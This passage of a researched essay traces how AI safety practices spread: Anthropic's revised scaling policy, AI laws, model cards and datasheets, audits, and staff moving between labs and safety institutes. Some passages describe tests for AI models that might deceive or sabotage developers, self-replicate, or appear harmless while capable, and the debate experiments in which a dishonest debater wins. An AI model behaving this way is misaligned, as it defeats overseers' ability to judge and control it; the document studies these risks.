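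Other critics are harsher. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed version 3.0 among reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, along with its enormous spending on computing power and its use of Claude to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including strict filters on biology and the delayed release of Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who describes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a lot but thinks circumstances forced some of them. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute condemned the company in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself. It also relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

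Some critics anticipated the problem. In 2023, one warned that labs might press ahead when a pause really mattered, and that people needed to know this as early as possible. The critic wanted each lab to publish separate policies for what it would do alone and what it would do under an international agreement. Anthropic's Version 3.0 is fairly close to that. If Anthropic had started with this approach, it would have avoided more than two years in which its supporters could believe it had promised more.

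Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is probably the best argument for the change. A company that has to stop work if it reports a high risk has a strong reason not to find one. The new system doesn't remove that reason entirely, because such a report could still drive away Anthropic's customers and lead to regulation. The case for version 3.0 therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can check the reports. Mowshowitz notes that METR has questioned the methods of one report but agreed that the risk was low.

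### Laws that require a framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they identify catastrophic capabilities, test for them and choose safeguards. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027.

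In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice, which is a recognised way to comply. Under the code, a company writes a safety framework and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This resembles the promise Anthropic dropped, though each company largely decides what counts as acceptable.

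None of these laws specifies the capability thresholds or the safeguards. A company can also write one document for the law and another for the public. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and Calvin complains that it contains no binding rules on models used inside the company.

The American laws may not last in their present form. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic drafted a federal bill, later leaked, that would override significant parts of state law. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that in November 2026 Amodei opposed a broad override of state laws and called his own legislative proposals a minimum.

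### Would regulators have invented them anyway?

No independent group seems to have proposed this kind of policy for AI labs by September 2023. Computer security firms tested systems but didn't tell clients to stop building them, and AI ethics researchers mostly studied harm from systems already in use. But Anthropic credited emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States as well as ARC Evals, so its policy wasn't entirely the work of safety researchers.

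Regulators already knew how to tie safeguards to thresholds. European rules on industrial accidents, for example, are stricter for factories that store more of a dangerous chemical. The EU was negotiating rules for general-purpose AI throughout 2023, and agreed that December on extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Those duties began in August 2025. Without early safety researchers, labs might therefore have started writing risk frameworks about two years later than they did.

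Those frameworks would probably have looked different. The EU's threshold measures how much computation a developer used, which is easy to check but only loosely related to what a model can do. A regulator starting from ordinary product safety would have asked for risk assessments and testing, but perhaps not for a list of capabilities that should stop development. The early researchers seem to have influenced content more than timing.

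Governments have copied some parts of the policies much more readily than others. Karnofsky observes that a law can far more easily require what companies already do than something new. By 2026 many companies had published frameworks, and laws began to require them to. Hardly any companies had shown that they could protect their models from state-backed hackers, and none of these laws specifically requires it.

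## What AI ethics researchers contributed

Anthropic's first scaling policy listed model cards among the safeguards for an ordinary model. AI ethics researchers, most of them at Google, had proposed model cards five years earlier for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. They wanted buyers to know, for example, whether a face-recognition program worked as well for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned men.

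### Protest and principles at Google

Margaret Mitchell, a language researcher from Microsoft, started Google's Ethical AI team in 2017. Timnit Gebru, also from Microsoft, joined in 2018 and led the team with her. DeepMind opened its Ethics and Society unit in October 2017 to study subjects ranging from fairness and inequality to misuse and the values AI should follow. Its outside fellows included Nick Bostrom and the economist Jeffrey Sachs, so it covered the concerns of both groups. However, it produced nothing that other labs copied as widely as the model card.

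The most visible change in Google's rules came from ordinary staff. In March 2018 journalists reported that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. Meredith Whittaker, a Google employee who had co-founded the AI Now Institute to study AI's social effects, helped lead the protest. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published its AI Principles.

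Google's principles set out seven aims, including avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and being accountable to people. They also listed four things Google would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose breaks international law or human rights. Google said it would still work with the military on subjects such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Google alone judged whether it was following the principles. In March 2019 it announced an outside advisory council, then cancelled it nine days later after staff objected to one of the members. It later removed the list of banned uses from the principles.

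The staff got less than they had asked for, but within about three months they had secured a public limit on what Google would build. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, had spent years negotiating with Google in private.

### What three companies changed after "Gender Shades"

Outside Google, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found a way to make companies fix a product. Buolamwini began the Gender Shades project in 2016 as her master's thesis at MIT, after face-detection software struggled to detect her own face (Algorithmic Justice League, *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*). *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The photographs showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

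Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but MIT News reported error rates of 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Two of the programs misclassified more than 46% of women with the darkest skin, which is little better than chance. Microsoft's program was wrong about only 6% of all the faces, so a customer who looked at the average would have missed the problem.

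Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017, about two months before naming them publicly. As in ordinary security disclosure, this gave the companies time to start fixing the problems. A second test in August 2018 measured how much the companies had improved.

| Company | Gap in error rate between worst- and best-served groups, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
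| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had left out, had gaps of 31.4 and 22.5 points in August 2018. This suggests that naming companies publicly made a difference, but nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they may have improved as well. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the outside test, because it had counted only answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence.

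A company can also improve on one test without fixing its other products. A US government study of 189 face-recognition algorithms later found that some wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

### Datasheets for datasets

When a program fails for one group of people, its training data is often the cause. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues therefore proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets manufacturers supply with electronic components. They did much of this work at Microsoft, before Gebru moved to Google.

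A datasheet covers why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. If the data concerns people, the creators also say whether those people consented and whether they can withdraw consent. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions in a datasheet.

Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip the section on law and ethics, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. On a lawyer's advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. They opposed filling in datasheets automatically because they wanted dataset creators to think about the answers while there was still time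 to change the dataset.

Full datasheets take time to write. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides them for only three popular datasets and uses a shorter format for the rest. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding questions about security to datasheets, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without one.

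In 2021, DeepMind published a datasheet for the text it used to train Gopher, and Google did the same for a large language model the next year. But in 2023, OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4's dataset, citing competition and safety. It felt it had to give reasons, which is some evidence of a norm, but it seems to have faced very few consequences for leaving the information out. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

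### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document of one or two pages for trained models. Eight of its nine authors, including Gebru, worked at Google, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto. One of the paper's examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section of the card | What the smile detector's card says |
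| --- | --- |
| Model details | An image-recognition network from 2018 |
| Intended use | Photo effects and help for blind people, but not judging emotions |
| Factors | Results by age and gender; skin type matters too, but the dataset doesn't label it |
| Metrics | Four kinds of error rate |
| Evaluation data and training data (two sections) | Separate parts of a public collection of celebrity photographs |
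| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | The people shown are public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | The labels allow only two genders, and a better test would record skin type and lighting |

The combinations matter because the averages for two groups can hide a failure where the groups overlap. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which hired white women as secretaries and Black men for its factories. The judges concluded that because the company hired both women and Black people, it couldn't be discriminating against Black women. The smile detector's figures for combinations of age and gender showed that when the program labeled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often about older men than about other groups.

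Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They didn't expect standards to prevent misleading cards soon, and also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that model cards and datasheets each have more than 2,000 academic citations, and that Hugging Face has adopted model cards. *What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that developers described training most often and filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that the cards serve engineers and regulators better than the people a model affects.

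In 2019 OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 and said it was inspired by Mitchell and colleagues' paper. It gave the paper the same credit for CLIP in 2021. Meta introduced the term "system card" in 2022 for a description of how Instagram ranks posts, which depends on several models working together. The next year OpenAI credited both model cards and Meta's system cards in its system card for GPT-4. Meta had no early safety team, so the change from model card to system card also came from outside the labs' early safety teams.

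The contents of these cards changed much more than their format. GPT-4's card covered weapons and self-copying as well as bias. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, runs to more than 200 pages and gives a lot of space to dangerous capabilities and to whether the model might deceive or sabotage its developers. It still reports tests for bias, but they are a small part of the document, partly because a chatbot has no single task on which to compare error rates. A lab could still report how well a chatbot answers the same questions in different languages and dialects.

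California's SB 53 combines the two traditions. It requires frontier developers to publish a model's intended uses, which Mitchell and colleagues had asked for, and the largest developers must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may publish all of this in a model card or system card.

Early safety researchers shaped the content of system cards, but probably did little to make companies adopt them sooner. In 2018, other researchers also proposed "data statements" and "nutrition labels" for datasets, and IBM proposed "factsheets" for AI services. Because several groups were working on the problem, companies would probably have adopted a similar document at about the same time even if Mitchell's team had not proposed model cards.

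### Audits before launch

An outside audit like "Gender Shades" takes place after a product is on sale, and the auditors can't see the training data. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launch. All of them except Raji worked at Google, including Mitchell and Gebru. They explained the procedure with two imaginary products: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and software that screens reports of child abuse.

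1. **Scoping.** The auditors ask what the product is for, whom it could affect and which of the company's principles apply.
2. **Mapping.** They interview staff and list ways the product could fail. The booth might not work for autistic customers or for people whose culture discourages smiling in photographs. A false alarm from the screening software could break up a family, and a missed case could cost a child's life.
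3. **Collecting documents.** They gather the model card, the datasheet and the design records, and can require the product team to write whatever is missing.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the product fail, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They agree on repairs with the engineers and write a report. The company might retrain the booth's model on more varied faces and turn off the automatic trigger by default. It might delay or cancel the screening software.

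The fourth stage resembles red-teaming. Raji and colleagues published it three months before Brundage and his co-authors recommended red teams in their 2020 report.

Because both clients are invented, the paper doesn't show that such an audit would change what a real company sells. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that the auditors work for the company they are judging and that an audit can turn into reputation management. The auditors also compare the product with the company's own principles, which may be vague.

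Ethics researchers also noticed that if a program works better for one group than another, engineers will ask how close to equal is close enough. Raji and colleagues pointed out that safety engineers usually set a limit on acceptable risk, and suggested that ethics researchers could develop similar standards. Without a limit, auditors have to win the argument over what gap is acceptable again for every product. Scaling policies later set limits in advance, but for weapons and autonomy rather than fairness.

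### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Ethics researchers also tried to change how scientists publish. In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues complained that computing papers described the benefits of new technology and ignored the harms. They proposed that peer reviewers, who decide which papers a conference accepts, should require papers to describe both. The next year critics on Twitter attacked a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that described software that generates a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice.

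For the 2020 NeurIPS conference, the organisers asked authors to add a statement on their work's broader impact. They also recruited ethics reviewers, some of them from companies' ethics teams. About 90% of papers included a discussion of impact, which averaged seven sentences. Thirteen papers went to the ethics reviewers, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds. Many researchers disliked the new rule, and one survey respondent compared writing the statements to writing fiction.

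Shevlane gives four reasons why the statements were weak:

- **Most papers are too small a unit.** They improve general methods, and society feels the effect only when many such improvements combine. The organisers let authors of very theoretical papers say that the question didn't apply, but a large share of the most important papers fit that description.
- **Authors want their papers accepted.** They therefore avoid saying anything a reviewer might dispute.
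- **Reviewers can only accept or reject a paper.** That gives them little control over how people later use the work.
- **Research and its applications are separate.** The people who write the papers often don't build the products.

Reviews often led researchers to change a paper's wording. In 2021 reviewers worried about a paper on recognising chess players by their style of play, because similar methods might identify people in other ways. Its authors added a section arguing that it was safer to study the method in chess first, and NeurIPS accepted the paper. The following year, authors submitting to another conference, ICLR, wrote that their work could contribute to AGI and that AGI might escape human control. A reviewer asked them to discuss only the effects of their own paper, and they replaced the warning with a sentence saying they foresaw no negative impact.

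In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist question, but it also expanded the ethics review to 105 reviewers. The exercise did very little to control dangerous technology, though Shevlane accepts that it might gradually change how researchers think, which he didn't try to measure. The ICLR case suggests that a system built on individual papers has particular trouble with the risks that worry existential-safety researchers.

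### "Stochastic Parrots" and the departures from Google

In late 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. They argued that training the models used a lot of energy, and that the training text came disproportionately from privileged groups and was too large for anyone to document properly. They also argued that a language model strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, so readers may wrongly trust its output. The claim about meaning has become harder to defend as models have improved, but the points about data don't depend on it.

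Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She replied that she would discuss a date for leaving unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. In December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He said it overlooked research on making large models more efficient and less biased. Some colleagues disputed this account, and one Google researcher said reviewers had always checked his papers for confidential material and never for how well they covered earlier research. Peer reviewers normally judge that coverage, and the conference accepted the paper. Dean's criticism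 may have been fair, but it seems a weak reason for withdrawing the paper.

More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the episode had made some staff feel. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google put Marian Croak in charge of its responsible-AI work. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned that April.

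The team had lost its founders and their manager within five months, and researchers elsewhere at Google had learned that criticising an important product could be risky. Google still kept publishing model cards. A company can keep filling in a standard document after the people who designed it leave, but research that questions a product needs managers who will tolerate it.

### Two sources of norms, and what they think of each other

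Documentation and audits work best for harm that already happens in ordinary use, because researchers can count a program's errors and compare them across groups. Attacks with AI-designed weapons haven't happened, so existential-safety researchers test whether models can design such weapons and ask companies to commit in advance to a response. A model card can report a terrible result without requiring the company to act. A scaling policy specifies a response, but only for a few capabilities, and the company can rewrite it.

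Some work belongs to both groups. "Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models" (2021) lists 21 risks, from discrimination and leaked private information to malicious use and environmental damage. Laura Weidinger led the team at DeepMind that wrote it, which included Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, Sean Legassick, who had helped run Ethics and Society, and Abeba Birhane, a prominent critic of harmful training data. Shevlane objects that "observed" risks in the paper were usually ones where researchers had made a model misbehave in an experiment, not ones where anyone had measured harm to society. The same objection applies to many tests for dangerous capabilities.

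The groups have also criticised each other sharply. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited "Stochastic Parrots" in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major responded that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from harm that companies are already causing, and makes the machines seem responsible instead of their owners. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later made an argument about safety as well as fairness: engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, so companies should build systems with a defined purpose.

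People who prioritize existential risk mostly argue that more is at stake. After leaving Google in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking control. But some existential-safety researchers think the ethics work helps their own cause. In 2020 Andrew Critch rated research on accountability as more helpful for preventing human extinction than research on learning people's preferences, because someone has to be able to hold AI companies responsible.

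The claim about distraction has some evidence against it, at least for the public. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk didn't make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Competition for engineers' time inside a lab could be more serious, but Rohin Shah says that at Google DeepMind the stricter testing rule already protects against present-day harm.

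## How staff who changed employers spread safety practices

Several of OpenAI's leading safety and policy staff left around the time Google was losing the founders of its Ethical AI team. Most of them started Anthropic, and others went to evaluation bodies and, later, governments. Their moves could explain why so many organisations adopted the same practices. But labs also read one another's papers and sign the same government pledges, so an employer may adopt a practice after someone arrives from a lab that used it, without that person being the reason.

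### Two waves of departures

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Readers in a forum discussion, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, listed others who had left, including Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Amanda Askell. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counts Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine other OpenAI employees among those who left.

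Not all of these eleven were safety researchers. Anthropic (2021) listed its team's earlier work when it raised its first $124 million in May 2021. The list included "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and learning from human preferences, but also GPT-3 and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power. The founders therefore brought knowledge of how to build large models as well as how to make them safer.

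| Person | Earlier post | Later posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei and at least ten colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic, from early 2021 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, January 2017 to January 2021 | Alignment Research Center (ARC), March 2021; US AI Safety Institute, April 2024 |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind, for four years | OpenAI, early 2021; Anthropic, May 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, then OpenAI | DeepMind, by 2022; UK AI Safety Institute, April 2024; Resolution, a research group he co-founded, by 2026 |
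| Elizabeth Barnes | DeepMind, then OpenAI | ARC's evaluation team, now METR |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI's board from 2017 | Carnegie Endowment, a think tank; Anthropic, January 2025 |

Most of these dates come from the people themselves or their employers. Christiano gives his own dates for OpenAI and ARC in *AI alignment*. The date of Leike's move to Anthropic comes from MDWiki's copy of his Wikipedia entry, *Jan Leike*.

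Staff who change employers can bring know-how, a written template or expectations about whom to hire. Former colleagues may also trust each other enough to share an unreleased model, and a new company can compete with the old one for a reputation for safety.

### Know-how and the debate experiments

Anthropic was training models on human feedback soon after it started. It reports that it first developed baseline techniques to make language models "helpful and harmless", then moved on to reinforcement learning. Although papers on the method had been published, hardly any lab without the original researchers used it on language models before ChatGPT, as Christiano's critic pointed out. Researchers who had used the method before probably knew things that the papers left out, such as how to instruct the people judging the answers. They also wanted to use it, so their success doesn't show whether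 other labs lacked the skill or just the interest.

Leike's move is easier to check because OpenAI already existed. According to *Jan Leike*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, he prototyped human-feedback training at DeepMind and then worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4 at OpenAI. But in 2020, before he arrived, OpenAI had used human feedback to train models to write summaries. Leike may have improved InstructGPT or sped up its development, but OpenAI would clearly have adopted the practice without him.

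DeepMind had worked on human feedback since 2017, so Irving didn't introduce it there either. He seems to have brought a more specific idea, having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

At OpenAI, Irving had hired Barnes, who tested the idea with people in place of AI systems. An honest and a dishonest debater argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know it. Barnes repeatedly found ways for the dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them. Eventually she found one she couldn't stop, in which the dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. When the honest debater said there must be a flaw, the dishonest one could ask where it was.

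By 2022 Irving's team at DeepMind was planning to make AI systems critique themselves, for example through debate. DeepMind was already interested in a similar idea. The introduction to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) mentions Leike's work at DeepMind on recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on human feedback help people judge more capable ones. DeepMind would probably have studied AI-assisted supervision without Irving, but his arrival is the most likely reason it took up debate.

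The idea also affected whom DeepMind hired. Irving's team advertised for cognitive scientists to run experiments on people, much as Barnes had done, and didn't require machine learning experience. This is weaker evidence of his influence, because Demis Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist and DeepMind had its own reasons to employ people who study the mind. DeepMind's other alignment team expected an explanation of how each new project would reduce existential risk. The team also held a two-hour workshop for more than 100 people, which spread its ideas within the company without anyone changing jobs.

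### A template that arrived before its author

Karnofsky's case shows that a practice can spread through a document before the person who promoted it changes employers. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted the kind of policy he and METR had pitched. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year later and joined full-time in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the following month that he was working on the policy as "a member of the technical staff" under Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

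The February 2026 rewrite came after he arrived, and he had pushed for it for about a year. It kept an idea from the template METR published in 2023, in which METR suggested that a lab might sometimes carry on despite unacceptable risks because its rivals were doing so, but should then openly tell its staff, its board and the authorities. Under the new policy, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, its risk report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain what it did to alert the public.

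Anthropic would probably have needed to rewrite its commitments soon anyway, because of the security its higher thresholds required. Karnofsky more plausibly influenced what replaced the old promises than whether they were replaced. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he had written at the Carnegie Endowment about voluntary commitments as a pragmatic way to reduce risk, which helps explain his preference for flexible commitments.

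### Former colleagues as testers and rivals

When OpenAI let ARC test GPT-4 in 2022, it was dealing with two former employees, Christiano and Barnes. While at OpenAI, Barnes had checked its code-writing models for misalignment before release, according to METR's page *Beth Barnes*. A lab takes a risk when it shows an unreleased model to outsiders, and knowing the testers probably made OpenAI more willing to take it, although nobody involved seems to have said so publicly.

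OpenAI had already used outside specialists to test DALL·E 2 earlier that year, so outside testing in general didn't depend on this friendship. The test for autonomous replication is more likely to have depended on it. Personal trust may also make testers hesitate to criticise people they know.

Labs can also build trust without anyone changing employers. In 2018 Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind and OpenAI had only just started working together on technical safety, and that he wanted them to work more closely. Their collaboration had already produced the 2017 paper on human preferences, at least three years before Leike changed employers.

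The evidence that rivalry spread safety practices is weaker. In the announcement of Amodei's departure, Sam Altman said OpenAI's focus on research, especially on safety, had "never been stronger". Tech Brew (2021) reported that by June 2021 OpenAI was adding human reviewers and a new system for monitoring how customers used its models. OpenAI may have wanted to counter the impression that its safety staff had left. But it had monitored customers since it launched its API in 2020, and Anthropic didn't yet sell a competing product.

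OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its scaling policy. Competition is a better explanation for the framework than staff changing employers, though METR's advice and Britain's AI Safety Summit fit the timing equally well.

### What OpenAI lost

The 2021 departures from OpenAI included the head of research, the head of policy and Daniela Amodei, the vice president for safety and policy. Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team, left separately. When one reader of the forum discussion wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI, another replied that Leike had joined and would lead it. OpenAI also put Mira Murati, who already ran products and partnerships, in charge of research and made safety a key part of her job.

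No one seems to have published a count of OpenAI's safety staff before or after these departures, so the company's actions are easier to compare.

| Period | Main safety practices at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2021 | Research on human feedback, staged release and a model card for GPT-2, rules and monitoring for API customers |
| 2021 to May 2024 | Human feedback in commercial products, expert red-teaming, ARC's test of GPT-4, system cards, the Preparedness Framework |
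| After May 2024 | More system cards and capability tests, and restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities |

OpenAI added practices after the first wave of departures and kept most of them after the second. This suggests that once a practice had become part of a launch, the company didn't need the people who had started it. But the table doesn't show how carefully OpenAI carried out each practice, and the company was also growing much richer. It might have done more if the staff who left had stayed.

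Turnover among leaders is easier to see. OpenAI started its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks. In July 2024 it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the post. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* cites a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also leaving. He had joined in 2021, the year after the Anthropic group began to leave. A successor can read the policy but may not know why colleagues chose or rejected a particular test.

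Replacing the researchers who left also shifted the shortage to other labs. OpenAI filled part of its gap in 2021 by hiring Leike from DeepMind, then lost him to Anthropic three years later. Moves between labs don't increase the number of safety researchers, though the field may benefit if the new employer gives them more computing power or more influence over decisions.

Irving suspects departures also change the opinions of those who remain. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he recalled disagreeing with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought if you trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and made it larger, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving was less sure, and his later experience at DeepMind made him more cautious. His team there trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, but when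 they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

One researcher has the impression that people who trust training to generalize in the right way may be more likely to stay at labs. If so, a lab's staff could become less worried even if the lab replaced everyone who left. Amodei only partly fits this pattern because he left OpenAI, though only to start another lab.

Broader data on who moves where would help test the idea. Most of the available evidence for 2025 and 2026 is press reports about individuals. TechBriefly (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI's safety and economics leads left for rivals. Journalists are more likely to notice a senior person leaving after an argument than a junior one leaving quietly. A useful dataset would record everyone who joined and left each safety team, along with the team's starting size.

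### Moves into government and evaluation

In April 2024, two early safety researchers went to work for governments. Irving joined the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Christiano joined its US counterpart. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates Christiano's appointment to April 16. Both institutes already had the idea of testing models before the two men arrived.

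When Irving joined the British institute, most of its technical work was already testing. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that, before joining, he asked what he would do if others were already covering evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list on a whiteboard. He ended up working mostly on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. His work covered both models too weak to do severe harm and models strong enough for misalignment to matter.

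The institute's turn to safety cases is a fairly clear example of one person, a researcher from DeepMind, changing what an institution works on. But British regulators have long required safety cases from nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, so the institute might eventually have turned to them anyway.

Christiano's job was to design and run tests of leading models for "capabilities of national security concern", according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. President Biden had already directed the department to set up the institute, so Christiano could influence the tests more than the decision to have them. The next administration re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST, its parent agency. The centre was still testing models that September,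 which suggests the testing didn't depend on the officials who started it.

Barnes's route gave her more control over the method. She told Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that METR starts with a story about how a disaster might happen and works backwards:

1. It asks what a model would have to do, such as find enough computers to run copies of itself.
2. It turns those activities into tasks that testers can safely run. The model can't really pay a criminal gang for servers, so the task has to be a substitute.
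3. It looks for shorter and cheaper tasks that still predict success at the long ones.

An engineer from Anthropic scored nothing on one of the tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed and never trying a simple one. A test like that could also make a capable model look harmless. Barnes had seen similar problems in her debate experiments at OpenAI, where people misunderstood what she was asking them to do. This seems to be a case of know-how moving with a person, since few researchers had spent years finding out how such tests go wrong.

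Irving now thinks many safety researchers at labs should follow him into government or nonprofits. He argues that labs already have many of them, so each extra one adds less, and that a lab would partly make up for the lost work of anyone who left. If the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the team, then when someone moves from a lab team of 50 to an institute with five researchers, the lab loses 1/50, or 0.02, and the institute gains 1/6, or about 0.17.

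The result depends heavily on the numbers. The UK institute has roughly 100 technical experts, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. Adding one more gains only about 0.01, so the move is worthwhile only if work there is at least twice as valuable as work at the lab. Irving has some reasons to think it is, since the institute can work with national security agencies and policymakers and finds senior researchers much harder to hire than junior ones. He also says other governments paid more attention to research from METR and similar groups when the institute presented it alongside its own.

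He believes the institute has already strengthened labs' safeguards. Its experts now need longer to get around them, which is consistent with his claim. But he helped run the institute, and labs had their own reasons to improve.

### Would papers and pledges have been enough?

Model cards spread without staff changing employers, since OpenAI could follow Google's paper without hiring its authors. The Seoul pledges of 2024 brought safety frameworks to companies with no connection to the early safety teams. Training with human feedback spread widely after ChatGPT succeeded.

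Staff moves therefore seem to have mattered most when a practice was difficult and few companies wanted it, as with human feedback before 2022 and tests for autonomy. A short form or a public pledge is much easier to copy. But staff moves also helped spread the pledges, because former lab staff helped governments write and promote them. Irving, for example, went to Seoul with the British delegation a month after joining the institute.

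Staff who moved between OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have carried practices over in detail, at least in how the companies train a model's character. Many of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Leike has worked on alignment at both, so each company probably understood the other's approach fairly well and still chose its own. Irving says Anthropic mostly explains the values it wants, with a few firm rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. The two companies have also chosen quite different technical safeguards.

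## What labs without early safety teams did

Most companies that now build large AI models never had an early safety team. When and why they adopted the same practices as the labs that did helps show how replaceable the early safety researchers were. Eight of these companies make a useful comparison group: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

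### Eight companies and their dates

Before 2020, none of the eight labs had a team devoted to catastrophic risk from AI. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were founded in 2023, and Zhipu in 2019. Microsoft had its AI Red Team and an office for responsible AI. Meta, then called Facebook, had researchers working on fairness and offensive content, and a large research lab under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. Amazon had security staff in its cloud business.

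| Company | Earliest red-teaming of AI | First system card or equivalent | First scaling policy, and months after Anthropic's | State in 2026 |
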